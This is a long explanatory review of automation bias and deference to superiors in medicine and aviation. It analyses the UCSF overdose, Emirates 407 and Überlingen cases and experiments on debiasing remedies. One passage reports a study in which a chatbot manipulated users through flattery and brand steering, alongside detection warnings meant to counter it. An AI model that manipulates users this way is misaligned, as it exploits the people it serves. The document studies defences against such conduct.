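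Hospital staff's own accounts suggest that their reasons for staying silent depend on their job. *Understanding determinants of infection control practices in surgery* describes interviews about why staff don't remind surgeons of good practice. Trainee surgeons deferred at least partly because they tended to assume that the consultant knew more, while for other staff the main barrier was fear of offending the surgeon or provoking a bad reaction. However, interviews are weak evidence about motives, because people are more comfortable saying they trusted an expert than admitting they were afraid of one.

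These results concern an order given in person. A doctor who finds a sepsis patient already on antibiotics is under less pressure, because the supervisor may be at home and may never learn that the doctor considered stopping the drugs. But that doctor also has no clear fact like the patient's refusal, and so has more reason to assume that the supervisor knew something the doctor doesn't.

### First officers who did not challenge the captain

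Some crashes result from captains' mistakes that first officers could have caught. *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994), a safety study by the US National Transportation Safety Board, covers 36 accidents and one less serious incident between 1978 and 1990. The Board had cited the crew's actions as a cause or contributing factor in each case.

The study identified 302 errors. In 31 of the 37 cases, at least one crew member failed to notice or challenge another's mistake. In 19 of them, the NTSB found that such a failure followed the last causal error, so catching that error may have been the crew's final chance to prevent the accident.

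The captain was flying in more than 80% of the cases. If captains and first officers normally fly about equally often, that is much more than expected by chance. It could mean that first officers are less willing to correct captains than captains are to correct first officers. But captains may also take the controls in difficult conditions, in which case their flights would have been more dangerous from the start.

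More than half of the first officers were in their first year in that role. Of the 15 crews with available data, 11 were on their first day flying together. A new first officer might hesitate to criticise a captain they had just met, but might also have good reason to think the captain knew better. We cannot tell whether inexperience or unfamiliarity made accidents more likely without knowing how many uneventful flights had similar crews.

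The same problem affects the study's main result. When a first officer speaks up in time and prevents the accident, the flight never enters the sample. We therefore can't use the 31 cases to estimate how often first officers fail to challenge captains, or how much safer flights are when first officers do challenge them.

Estimates also depend on what investigators count as a failure. GAO, which audits US government programmes, reviewed 169 accidents involving major airlines between 1983 and 1995 and judged that pilots had contributed to about 30% of them. In about 15 accidents, or about a third of those to which pilots contributed, it judged that the pilots had not followed the principles of crew resource management, which include questioning a wrong order. The NTSB study's figure for monitoring and challenging failures was 84%, but that category was broader because it included any failure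 to catch a colleague's mistake.

That breadth makes the result hard to interpret as deference. A first officer who said nothing when the aircraft was too low may not have noticed, or may have noticed and kept quiet out of trust in the captain, respect for the captain's right to decide or fear of the reaction. The mistake that most often went unchallenged was a captain's failure to make a necessary tactical decision. Such a failure may be harder to challenge because the first officer can keep waiting in case the captain is about to act.

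### Combining machine advice with a supervisor's action

None of these studies varied a machine's recommendation and a supervisor's earlier action separately. The claim that their effects add up, as they do in the sepsis example, is therefore an inference from separate studies of machine advice and of colleagues.

The inference is plausible but could easily be wrong. A doctor who continues antibiotics because the supervisor ordered them might do so with or without an alarm. Software could even weaken deference to a supervisor when its output differs from the supervisor's diagnosis. A trainee who would never tell a supervisor that the diagnosis looks wrong might be willing to mention that the software suggests something else.

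An experiment could test this with four versions of the same written case. Doctors would be told about the alarm, the supervisor's decision to give antibiotics, both or neither, and then estimate the probability of sepsis. In the versions without an alarm, the ward should have no alarm system, because silence from a working one would be evidence against sepsis. If the two influences add up, doctors told about both should give higher estimates than those told about only one.

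Greater certainty could be justified, because two independent opinions deserve more weight than one. To detect double-counting, the researchers would have to vary what the supervisor knew. Some doctors would read that the supervisor examined the patient and decided on antibiotics before the alarm went off, and others that the supervisor prescribed them because of the alarm, without seeing the patient. With the numbers in the sepsis example, the correct probabilities are 78% and 47%, respectively. Doctors who answer close to 78% in both cases are counting the alarm twice.

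The same experiment could separate the other reasons for deference. Some doctors could read that a supervisor prescribed the antibiotics, and others that an equally accurate colleague of their own rank did. Any difference between the groups' answers would reflect authority or the social consequences of disagreeing. Asking some doctors to answer anonymously and others to defend their answer to the supervisor would measure the effect of those consequences. The doctors would also need to say whether they would continue the antibiotics, since fear of an argument might affect only that decision.

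## Accident and case investigations

In real accidents, a person can learn of a machine's output and a colleague's earlier action within seconds of each other. Investigators can sometimes work out from recordings, paperwork and interviews who saw what and in what order. In two well-documented cases, one in a hospital and one in a cockpit, people accepted incorrect machine output. In a third, pilots rejected correct machine advice after an air traffic controller had told them to do the opposite.

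### Thirty-nine antibiotic pills

In 2013, a nurse at a children's hospital of the University of California, San Francisco gave 16-year-old Pablo Garcia 39 times the intended dose of the antibiotic Septra. Garcia has a rare condition that causes repeated infections, and had come in for a fairly routine colonoscopy, according to The Doctor Weighs In's *Wachter's Digital Doctor Explores the Dark Side of Health IT*. Robert Wachter, a professor of medicine at the university, later talked to the nurse and told the story in his book *The Digital Doctor*.

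The trouble started well before the pills reached the boy. Telecare Aware's *Weekend Must Read* quotes Wachter's account, in which a young physician used the electronic health record and set off a process that could never have happened on paper. Wachter also blames alarm fatigue, which MetaFilter's *The Overdose* summarises as doctors and pharmacists learning to ignore computer alerts because they are so common.

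The World's *When technology goes wrong in your doctor’s office* (2016) reports that the nurse, Brooke Levitt, had 39 shrink-wrapped pills and a prescription for all of them. She had worked at the hospital for 10 months, and the dose seemed like a lot. She thought of checking with the head nurse, who was busy, but decided not to. She scanned the barcode on the first pill, and the system confirmed a dose of 39. She then began to wonder whether there was a special reason for it. The boy swallowed them all. WGBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016) reports that hours later he had a seizure and stopped breathing, but survived.

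A barcode scan checks whether the pill in the nurse's hand matches the order in the computer, so it can catch a wrong drug but not a wrong order. The scan was no evidence that the dose was right, because the screen would have shown 39 pills whether or not anyone had meant to prescribe that many. If Levitt took the scan as a second opinion, she counted the order as evidence twice, like the reviewer in the sepsis example. The head nurse could have asked what such a dose was for, and so might have caught the mistake.

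Levitt's doubt is the most informative detail because it shows that she noticed the problem, which makes inattention a poor explanation. She may have closed the question too early, or looked for reasons to believe the order instead of to reject it. But interrupting a busy senior colleague also has drawbacks, and someone fairly new to a hospital may expect to see some doses she doesn't recognise.

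When Wachter asked what she had been thinking, she said she had thought what a good kid he was to take all those pills, and then began to cry. If she remembered correctly, her doubt had faded by then, so she probably no longer believed the dose was wrong. Wachter told WGBH that "in retrospect, she knows this is crazy", but she had to decide before the seizure, with a screen that matched the prescription.

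### A wrong digit at Melbourne

Events in a cockpit are better recorded than those at a patient's bedside. *Tailstrike and runway overrun* (2011), by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), uses the cockpit voice recording, the flight plan and interviews to follow one typing error through a series of checks.

On the night of 20 March 2009, the crew of Emirates flight 407 were preparing to fly an Airbus A340 with 275 people on board from Melbourne to Dubai. The first officer had to type the take-off weight into a laptop that calculated the speeds, flap position and engine thrust. The aircraft's computer gave the weight as 361.9 tonnes. He meant to add a tonne for last-minute changes and type 362.9, but he typed 262.9, most likely because the 2 key is next to the 3.

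The laptop then calculated figures for an aircraft 100 tonnes lighter. It gave 145 knots as the speed at which to raise the nose, instead of the correct 161. It also gave 74°C instead of 43°C for the "flex" temperature, a setting that reduces engine thrust.

The green dot speed is the speed at which the aircraft flies most efficiently with its flaps and wheels up. It depends mainly on weight, so the airline used it to catch gross errors. The laptop's value and the aircraft computer's were supposed to agree to within 2 knots, but the laptop gave 225 knots and the aircraft computer gave 265.

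| Local time | What the pilots were doing | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 21:58:44 to 21:59:10 | First officer runs the calculation and copies the results onto the flight plan | He thought the flex temperature looked high and meant to check it, but other tasks distracted him |
| 22:00:31 to 22:01:00 | Captain checks what the first officer typed | He began aloud, continued silently and became distracted |
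| Due at about 22:01 | Both compare the laptop's weight with the aircraft computer's, aloud | They left this out |
| 22:01:54 to 22:02:07 | Both compare the figures in the aircraft's computer with those on the flight plan | The figures matched, because both sets came from the laptop |
| 22:02:07 | Captain reads out the laptop's green dot speed, 225 knots | First officer said "checked", but did not recall comparing it with anything |
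| 22:02:25 to 22:03:26 | First officer reads out the weight from the aircraft's computer, then the one on the flight plan | He read 361.9, then 326.9, and at once corrected himself to 362.9. He changed the 2 on the flight plan to a 3 |
| Towards the end of the same check | First officer reads out the aircraft computer's green dot speed, 265 knots | Captain hesitated and said "yes" |

The crew left the gate seven minutes ahead of schedule. During take-off the nose rose slowly and the tail hit the runway. The captain applied full thrust, and the aircraft left the ground just beyond the end of the paved surface and struck a light and several antennas. The crew dumped fuel over the bay and landed back at Melbourne.

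The spoken comparison of weights was the best chance to catch the error, because it would have compared 262.9 with a figure that did not come from the laptop. Comparing the speeds could not have helped, however carefully the pilots did it. By 22:02:07, the wrong figures had passed from the laptop to the flight plan and the aircraft's computer, and the pilots had confirmed that the copies agreed. This resembles diagnosis momentum, because the figures had come to seem approved without any new evidence. The ATSB suggests that the first officer's "checked" may have made the captain more willing to accept the second green dot speed, as if someone had already verified it.

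The first officer's pen stroke looks more like confirmation bias. He had the wrong weight in front of him in his own handwriting, and he explained it away as a copying mistake. He had already stowed the laptop and did not take it out again to check what he had typed. He had just read 361.9 from the aircraft's computer, so he expected to see 362.9 next. He was right about the aircraft's weight but wrongly assumed that the laptop had used 362.9. By correcting the flight plan, he also removed the captain's chance to notice the discrepancy.

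At first he could not recall when he had made the change. He remembered after the investigators played him the recording, so it may have shaped his account of what he had been thinking. The flight plan is firmer evidence, because it shows a 2 with a tail added.

The captain's "yes" is harder to classify. Both green dot speeds began with a 2 and ended with a 5, and he was looking for a difference of a few knots, so he may have checked only the last digit. He may also have relied on his memory of the laptop's figure instead of a written one. His hesitation suggests that he was thinking about the number, but what he thought is unknown.

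Both pilots trusted the process. The captain said that in his experience the laptop's figures were "always right". Both had seen the airline's checks catch typing errors, so each had reason to expect that a later check would catch anything he missed. The relief captain usually checked the calculation himself but could not that night, partly because people in the cockpit were blocking his way to the second laptop.

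The crew also had little chance of spotting the error by instinct. In the previous two months, they had flown at take-off weights from about 150 to 370 tonnes, and all four pilots on board had seen figures similar to the wrong ones in the same type of aircraft. The captain and first officer said such figures had become "just numbers". They could have recognised the error only by comparing the right two numbers, which makes this a milder case of over-reliance than shutting down an engine when five other indicators show no fire.

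The ATSB lists a dozen contributing factors, including the typing error, the distraction, the skipped tasks, the wide range of weights and the lack of a fixed place on the form for the green dot speed. None of the four diagnostic biases is on the list.

### An instruction to descend over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona collided with a Boeing cargo aircraft near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people aboard the two aircraft. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German Federal Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Investigation (BFU), reconstructs the final minute almost second by second.

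Both aircraft carried a collision-avoidance system called TCAS. When two aircraft get dangerously close, it advises one crew to climb and the other to descend. It works independently of air traffic control, as a last safeguard against controller error.

Five people sat in the Tupolev's cockpit. The commander was flying under the supervision of an instructor, who held a senior post in the airline and was in command that night. A copilot with no assigned duties sat behind them. At 21:34:42 UTC, TCAS warned both crews of nearby traffic. The Tupolev crew had by then been discussing the Boeing on their display for well over a minute.

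Seven seconds later, a controller in Zurich told the Tupolev's crew to descend quickly because of crossing traffic. The instructor ordered the descent before the controller had finished speaking. At 21:34:56, the commander pushed the nose down just as TCAS advised a climb. "It says climb," the copilot said. "He is guiding us down," the instructor answered, meaning the controller. The copilot asked, "Descend?"

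At 21:35:02, the commander pulled back on the controls, and the descent stopped getting steeper. A second later the controller, who had received no reply, repeated his instruction more emphatically. The commander pushed forward again. The controller added that the other aircraft was ahead to the right, but the copilot pointed out that it was on the left. At 21:35:24, TCAS advised a steeper climb, and the copilot again said that it was telling them to climb. Eight seconds later their aircraft hit the Boeing, which had been descending on the advice of its own TCAS.

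The instructor knew what TCAS advised but followed the controller instead, which is the opposite of automation bias. BFU assumes that the crew would have obeyed TCAS if the controller had not already told them to descend. That is plausible, since the Boeing's crew, who had received no such instruction, began to follow TCAS within about two seconds. But the two crews also differed in their training and manuals, so the comparison is weak.

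Even if the BFU is right, the accident does not show that the instructor anchored on the controller's instruction. He might have obeyed the controller just as readily if the TCAS advisory had come first, because he trusted controllers more or because he thought the rules required it.

The rules were unclear. The Tupolev's manual described air traffic control as the basic system for avoiding collisions, which could suggest that a controller's instruction took priority, but elsewhere it prohibited manoeuvres against TCAS advice. The pilots had attended a course on TCAS but had never practised responding to it in a simulator.

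BFU gives three possible reasons for the instructor's decision. He may have expected the controller to resolve the conflict, he may have had reservations about TCAS, or he may not have known that it normally sends the other aircraft the opposite way. BFU could not determine which of these was true, or whether several were.

What happened next looks more like diagnosis momentum. The BFU thinks the controller's second instruction made the crew surer of their decision. But he repeated himself because nobody had answered him, and he did not know about the TCAS advice, so the repetition gave the crew almost no new information about which way to go. The commander's brief pull on the controls may mean that he was wavering until he heard the second instruction, but this cannot be confirmed.

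Seniority probably mattered too. The BFU describes a steep difference in authority between the instructor and the others, and says the autocratic way he made the decision could have discouraged them from objecting. The copilot raised the TCAS advice twice, but not forcefully enough to make the instructor reconsider. As with the trainees who obeyed the transfusion order, there is no record of what the copilot privately thought.

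The controller also made a mistake that resembles premature closure. Once he saw the Tupolev descending, he considered the problem solved and turned to an Airbus approaching a nearby airport. He did not notice that the Boeing was descending too. He might have kept watching if he had been less busy, but he was working alone at two workstations with a faulty telephone system, and the Airbus had already called him twice.

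The BFU later recommended that international rules require pilots to follow TCAS even when a controller has told them to do something else. More scepticism of machines would not have helped these pilots, because they needed to know when to follow TCAS over the controller.

### Finding biases once the outcome is known

Readers of these cases already know how they ended, so the warning signs are easy to see. Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable than it was after learning what happened. It affects judgments about other people's reasoning as well as about events.

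In *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?*, Zwaan and colleagues (2017) asked physicians to identify the cognitive biases in accounts of medical cases. The physicians disagreed about which biases a case showed, and they identified more biases when the outcome was bad.

Some of the disagreement may be about words. The teaching guides described earlier classify the same biases differently, so two physicians could agree about what a doctor did wrong and still choose different labels. Stricter definitions might reduce this disagreement, but only if the account records how the doctor reached the diagnosis.

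A bigger problem is that knowing the outcome can affect how readers judge the reasoning that led to it. A bad outcome is only weak evidence of bad reasoning, because good reasoning sometimes leads to harm and bad reasoning often doesn't. Readers can reasonably give it a little weight, especially when the account has gaps. The outcome also doesn't show which bias was involved, since a doctor who anchored and a doctor who stopped searching too soon could cause a patient the same harm.

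How someone asks about an error can also affect the answer. The Hospitalist reports a survey in which Belanger asked 99 doctors to comment on bad outcomes in emergency care. Doctors who first answered questions about their own experience of system problems were 1.7 times as likely to blame the system for those outcomes. An investigator who starts with a list of cognitive biases might likewise find more biases than one who starts with the staffing rota.

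Investigators of the same accident can emphasise different causes. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* identifies the Swiss air traffic service as the party BFU's report criticised most widely, though a newspaper summary might end by blaming the Tupolev's pilots. The causes BFU identified include the crew's decision, the controller's late instruction, the contradictory rules and the managers who had for years let one controller work alone at night. A later re-analysis, *Final Report*, found minor inconsistencies in the English version of BFU's report and looked more closely at what influenced how the controller dealt with the crews and neighbouring control centres.

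It therefore helps to keep the record of what people did apart from the labels that a reader could add:

| What the person did | Label a reader could add | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Levitt doubted the dose, scanned a pill and gave all 39 | Premature closure | The head nurse was busy and the scan seemed to settle the question |
| The first officer changed 262.9 to 362.9 without checking the laptop | Confirmation bias | He knew the true weight and thought he had miscopied it |
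| The captain accepted 265 knots after reading out 225 | Diagnosis momentum | He was distracted, or compared only the last digits |
| The instructor continued the descent after TCAS advised a climb | Anchoring | He thought that controllers took priority |

Some of these labels may be correct. The first officer's label has the strongest support, because the recording and the altered flight plan show that he had the contrary evidence and what he did with it. But the explanations in the last column fit the same actions, and none of the records is detailed enough to rule them out.

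Good investigators take some precautions against hindsight. ATSB reviewed two months of the pilots' flights and found that a weight like 262.9 tonnes would have seemed ordinary to them, although it looks obviously wrong after the accident. BFU likewise considered what the instructor could have known and concluded that one can understand why he thought his decision was correct. These precautions make a mistake easier to understand, but they don't prove what caused it.

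### Accidents that never happened

Like the NTSB's study of crews, these investigations leave out errors that someone caught in time. If the captain had noticed the 40-knot difference, nobody would have written a report.

Undetected errors may be common even when nobody's reasoning is especially biased. The ATSB cites a study by Thomas and colleagues, who observed normal airline flights and found that crews detected fewer than half of their own errors. Defences such as checklists caught only 0.8%. If an airline has five independent checks that each catch half of all typing errors, about 3% of those errors will still get past all five. Across thousands of flights, a few crews will miss an error at every check by chance, and this will look like an extraordinary chain of mistakes.

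The Melbourne checks were not independent, which made such a chain more likely. The same distractions affected both pilots, and one check compared the laptop's figures with copies of the same figures. The ATSB found that serious events involving wrong take-off figures had occurred at least once a year over two decades, across many operators and types of aircraft. This suggests a widespread weakness in the procedures, although it doesn't rule out biases that many pilots share.

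Reconstructions are better at ruling out explanations than at choosing among those that remain. The Emirates crew were ahead of schedule, and the ATSB found it unlikely that fatigue had affected them, so neither a late departure nor exhaustion explains the missed checks well. The Tupolev's copilot repeated the TCAS advice aloud and the instructor answered him, so the crew did hear it. Levitt questioned the dose before she gave it. A louder alarm or a clearer display might have changed little for her or the instructor, because both already had the warning and had found a reason to go ahead.

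## Experiments on reducing deference to wrong advice

The four biases and misplaced trust in a machine each need a different remedy. The table lists some possible remedies with the problem each should reduce.

| Remedy | Problem it should reduce | Possible cost |
|---|---|---|
| Judging the case before seeing the advice | Anchoring | The reviewer keeps a mistake that the machine would have corrected |
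| Completing set checks before closing the case | Premature closure | Extra time on cases where the first answer was right |
| Looking for evidence against the answer | Confirmation bias | Unnecessary doubts about good advice |
| Hiding an earlier conclusion from the next reader, or recording where it came from | Diagnosis momentum | Hiding it can remove useful information |
| Stating how often the machine is right | Misplaced trust | The same figure appears beside good and bad advice |

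Breast screening studies in England and the Netherlands have already tested hiding an earlier conclusion, with different results. Most experiments on the other remedies took place in simpler settings.

A remedy can reduce over-reliance just by making people reject more advice of every kind, and whether it then improves their decisions depends on how accurate the machine is. Suppose that reviewers choose between two answers, and that a remedy leads them to reject 60% of wrong recommendations instead of 40%, but to accept only 85% of correct ones instead of 90%. If the machine is right 75% of the time, reviewers gain 5 correct answers in every 100 cases and lose about 4, a small improvement. If the machine is right 90% of the time, they gain 2 and lose 4.5, so the remedy makes them less accurate overall.

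### Making people think before they see the advice

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested cognitive forcing functions, which interrupt quick judgments and push people to think a decision through. Checklists and diagnostic time-outs are examples from medicine. The researchers showed 199 online workers pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. The workers picked both ingredients from lists of about ten.

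A simulated AI suggested food replacements. On a quarter of the questions, it missed the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing something else, such as the broccoli instead of the rice. Two ordinary designs showed the suggestion immediately with an explanation, and one also gave the AI's confidence when it was unsure. Of the three forcing designs, one made people wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, one made them answer before seeing it, and one showed it only if they clicked a button.

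| | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed the right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Removed the right ingredient, AI right (estimated) | 40% | 72% | 67% |
| Removed the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Both choices right, AI wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| Both choices right, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |

The estimates in the second row follow from the rows above and below it, given that the AI was wrong on three of every twelve questions.

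When the AI was wrong, people using a forcing design followed its choice of which ingredient to remove in 48% of cases, compared with 64% for people using the ordinary designs. For the full answer, which included the replacement, the figures were 26% and 30%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The forcing designs recovered less than half of the accuracy that people lost by seeing wrong advice.

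The forcing designs made no significant difference to accuracy over all the questions. They raised accuracy by an estimated 19 points when the AI was wrong but lowered it by about 5 points when the AI was right. Because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, these effects may have largely cancelled out. If it had been right 90% of the time, the same gains and losses would have left people 2 to 3 points less accurate overall. The 5-point loss is uncertain, but a loss of that size can outweigh a much larger gain on wrong advice when the AI is usually right.

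All three forcing designs gave people a chance to form a view before they saw the AI's, so all three should reduce anchoring. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between them. But the designs could also have worked in other ways. Anyone who never clicked the button to see the suggestion could not follow a wrong one, and a 30-second wait might have lowered people's opinion of the AI. A useful comparison group would see the suggestion at once and then wait 30 seconds before answering. If it did as well as the group that waited for the suggestion, the extra time would matter more than the order.

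Users rated the forcing designs as slightly more complex than the ordinary ones (2.95 compared with 2.64 on a five-point scale), but not as significantly more difficult, less trustworthy or less appealing. Buçinca and colleagues still describe a trade-off, because people who trusted or liked a design more tended to do worse with it when the AI was wrong. The causation could run the other way, since people who noticed the AI's mistakes would have good reason to trust it less.

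They also conclude that forcing mostly helped people who enjoy demanding mental work. The share who removed the right ingredient despite wrong advice rose from 8% to 29% among these people, but it rose nearly as much among the rest, from 9% to 26%. Their conclusion depends more on the full answers, where accuracy rose from 2% to 11% in the first group and from 3% to about 6% in the second. Only the larger rise was statistically significant, but that is weak evidence that the two groups really differed.

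Later work raises doubts about whether harder thinking is what reduces over-reliance. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* describes two experiments that showed some people only part of the explanation for an AI's suggestion, to make them think more about it. In one, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced over-reliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more.

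If the extra thinking had been the main benefit, partial explanations should have done better. Full explanations may have made the suggestions easier to check, since anyone can add up the lengths along a route. A medical student reading an argument for a drug has no such simple test, which could be why explanations made wrong advice more persuasive in Khanna and colleagues' experiment.

### Asking people to question the answer

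People can still look for reasons to doubt a machine's answer after they have seen it. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, studied this with 214 people using an AI for writing tasks. The AI produced a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, one group answered short questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, a second answered questions about how the result would change if a key step were different, a third answered both kinds, and a control group answered neither.

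The questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance the most, without making the task more mentally demanding. Asking both kinds of question seemed to bring no further benefit and may have done harm. Participants, however, thought the questions about changing a step were more helpful, so users' opinions seem to be a poor guide to which remedy works.

Selective accessibility is one possible reason for the difference. If an AI plans to summarise product reviews, a question about the plan's assumptions might lead someone to wonder whether the reviews are genuine. A question about changing one step leaves the rest of the plan in place, so the person may keep thinking about how it would work. This would also fit Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer's results with experts who argued against an anchor. But a writing plan differs greatly from a diagnosis because it has no single correct answer.

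Involving people in setting up a system can also make them defer to it more. *If I Had All the Time in the World* (Bach, Nørgaard and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment by Solomon in which people received advice for a fantasy baseball game. Those who believed they had customised the system were more likely to follow its recommendations, whether or not they were accurate. A doctor who adjusts the settings of a sepsis alarm might likewise start to treat its warnings as partly their own judgment.

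Another approach makes it harder to reach evidence that agrees with the user's opinion. Bach and colleagues cite a study by Rieger and colleagues in which a warning message covered search results that matched the user's existing opinion. People engaged with those results less. Confirmation bias affects this kind of search, but people may simply have avoided the extra effort of uncovering a result. A hospital would also have to be careful about hiding evidence from doctors. It could instead list the findings that count against an alarm before those that support it.

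Teaching people to question their own reasoning, without building the questions into the task, has a weaker record. In a controlled trial that Bach and colleagues cite, Sherbino and colleagues (2014) trained medical students to use cognitive forcing strategies, but the trained students made no fewer diagnostic errors than the control group. Royce and colleagues, also cited there, argue that studies of such teaching often bear little resemblance to real clinical decisions, so the training might help more in practice than in tests. But using it is also harder than answering questions built into the task, because people have to recognise for themselves when to use it.

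People might learn more from experiencing a machine's failures than from a lesson about bias. The experiments on early impressions by Nourani and colleagues and by Beck and colleagues gave conflicting results on whether seeing failures early helps. People trained with failures would probably have to be told which ones they had missed.

### Warnings at the moment of advice

A warning can spare people from having to work out for themselves when to be careful. *AI Watchdog* (2026) tested this with 150 people who made decisions while talking to a chatbot that tried to manipulate them, for example by flattering them or favouring a brand. Some people learned about such tactics beforehand. Others received a warning when a second AI system detected manipulation in the conversation. Half of each of these groups also had to write a response, which was meant to make them think.

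| Condition | Steered recommendations followed |
|---|---|
| No help | 71.7% |
| Advance briefing | 60.0% |
| Advance briefing and writing exercise | 59.3% |
| Warning during the conversation | 53.7% |
| Warning and required written response | 63.0% |

Only the plain warning made a statistically significant difference compared with no help. In one of the decisions, half of the people without help chose a hotel that was more expensive and had a lower rating, compared with 13% of those who saw the plain warning.

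The researchers had expected the warning with a written response to work best. They suggest that writing may have used up attention that people needed to judge the chatbot's message, but they did not measure attention. The 9-point gap between the two kinds of warning could also easily be due to chance, because each group had only about 30 people. The results are compatible with the written response making no difference, but also with it cancelling the warning's entire benefit.

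*AI Watchdog* also cites an experiment by Vejandla and colleagues (2026) on decisions about mental health emergencies, in which cognitive forcing failed to counter advice from a biased AI. This result and the mixed results on explanations and writing plans make it hard to recommend cognitive forcing in general. The benefit seems to depend on what people have to think about and whether they know enough to reach a better answer.

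The plain warning changed people's choices without making them more likely to report that the chatbot was manipulating them. Across all groups, 80% of participants never flagged a manipulative message. These results suggest that people may be able to resist bad advice without recognising it. The warning may have made participants generally warier of the chatbot, in which case they might also have rejected good advice. The compliance rates cover only recommendations that the chatbot was steering people towards, so they don't show whether this happened.

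### Accuracy figures and traffic lights

The team behind the earlier trial of flawed GPT-4o suggestions also ran the most direct test with doctors. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 72 physicians trained in the use of AI to diagnose six written cases each, with or without a "nudge". A nudge is a change in how a choice is presented that is meant to influence behaviour without restricting options. The physicians could choose whether to look at recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put serious errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

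The nudge had two parts. One told physicians how accurate ChatGPT had been on standard sets of medical questions, and the other put a confidence rating and a coloured light beside each recommendation. According to the trial's registration on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, three language models would rate their confidence in the recommendation, and the average would determine the colour:

| Light | Average confidence of the three models |
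|---|---|
| Red | Below ChatGPT's usual accuracy |
| Orange | Above its usual accuracy but below 100% |
| Green | 100% |

For example, if ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 90%, ratings of 95%, 90% and 80% would average 88% and produce a red light. Ratings of 100%, 100% and 97% would produce an orange light, so a green light required a rating of 100% from all three models.

Blinded reviewers scored the reasoning of physicians who received the nudge 7.6 percentage points higher on average than that of physicians who did not (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This result supports the nudge, but the interval includes both very small and large benefits.

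The 7.6 points are an average over all six cases. If the nudge made no difference when the recommendations were correct, it raised scores by about 15 points when they were flawed. If it made physicians doubt correct recommendations and lowered scores by 5 points on those cases, it raised them by about 20 points on the flawed ones. It could also have helped with both kinds of advice, since an orange or green light might have encouraged some physicians to accept a correct recommendation they would otherwise have dismissed. These possibilities have different implications for a hospital where the machine is usually right.

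In the team's earlier trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, errors in three of six recommendations lowered scores by 14 points. The nudge recovered the equivalent of about half that loss, although the confidence interval runs from a tenth to nearly all of it. The comparison is rough because the two trials used different models and different physicians.

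Qazi and colleagues call the general accuracy figure an "anchoring cue", but it should mainly affect trust. Physicians can use it to judge how often to expect a mistake, but not to identify which recommendation contains one. The coloured light provides that information. Each physician in the trial saw both the figure and the light or neither, so the result does not show which one helped.

The light also makes it harder to tell whether the nudge reduced automation bias. It gave physicians a second opinion from other machines, which could have improved their scores even if they weighed evidence as before. A physician who knew nothing about a case could have done better just by rejecting every recommendation with a red light, but would then be deferring to the light instead of the recommendation. To test for this, researchers could put a misleading light beside some recommendations and see whether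 physicians noticed.

The lights may also catch planted errors more easily than mistakes a language model makes itself. The registration lists GPT-5.1 as one of the three models that would provide the ratings, and ChatGPT-5.1 also wrote the recommendations. Once the researchers had inserted an error, GPT-5.1 would often be rating an answer it would not have given. A model may be more confident in its own mistakes, and models trained on similar material may share them. The light could then be orange or green when it should be red.

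Other evidence on confidence signals is less encouraging. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference between explanations alone and explanations with the AI's confidence. In Rastogi and colleagues' experiment, showing the AI's low confidence helped only modestly. A coloured light may be easier to use than a percentage, and ratings from several models may be more informative than one model's own, but neither experiment tested this.

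Designers can also give doctors something to check, such as a citation. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered 70.8% of questions correctly without help and 82.6% with a language model. When they judged that a cited source supported the model's answer, they were more likely to adopt correct recommendations (77% vs. 34% without such a source) but much less likely to resist wrong ones (35% vs. 92%).

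Like the explanations in Khanna and colleagues' experiment, the citations did not help physicians tell good advice from bad. But the physicians themselves judged whether a source supported the answer. A physician already persuaded by the model's answer might have found support in a source that a sceptic would have dismissed, which would be confirmation bias. Part of the citation's apparent effect could therefore come from the physician's existing belief. If people who had not seen the model's answer rated the same sources, their ratings would help distinguish the effect of the citation from that of the belief.

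### Extra steps in a busy clinic

A remedy that works in an experiment may fail in a clinic if doctors don't have time to use it. Bach and colleagues studied this problem at Aalborg University Hospital in Denmark, where ophthalmologists used AI that marked suspected diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness, on pictures of the eye. In 2018, Denmark had 383 ophthalmologists for close to 700,000 patients, or about 1,800 patients each.

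The researchers first observed ophthalmologists at work and interviewed them. They found concerns about anchoring and some misunderstanding of what the AI could do. It looked only for diabetic retinopathy, so an unmarked image could still show glaucoma or a tumour. A doctor who took an unmarked image to mean a healthy eye would make an omission error, even if the AI had made no mistakes. A plain statement of which diseases the AI ignores might prevent some of these errors and would take almost no time to read.

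Bach and colleagues then built a prototype with three remedies from earlier research. "Hear the story first" is meant to get doctors to consider the case before settling on an answer. In "decision justification," doctors give reasons for their conclusion, and in "consider the opposite," they give arguments against it. Six ophthalmologists gave their opinions of the prototype.

The doctors recognised the danger of anchoring but disagreed about whether the extra steps would make them more accurate, and some thought their accuracy could not improve further. They generally thought the steps could help them stay focused through the day, but many worried about working more slowly. These are opinions from a handful of doctors at one hospital, not measurements of errors or time. Doctors are often unaware of their own biases, as Bach and colleagues note, so a doctor's belief that a remedy is unnecessary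 is weak evidence against it.

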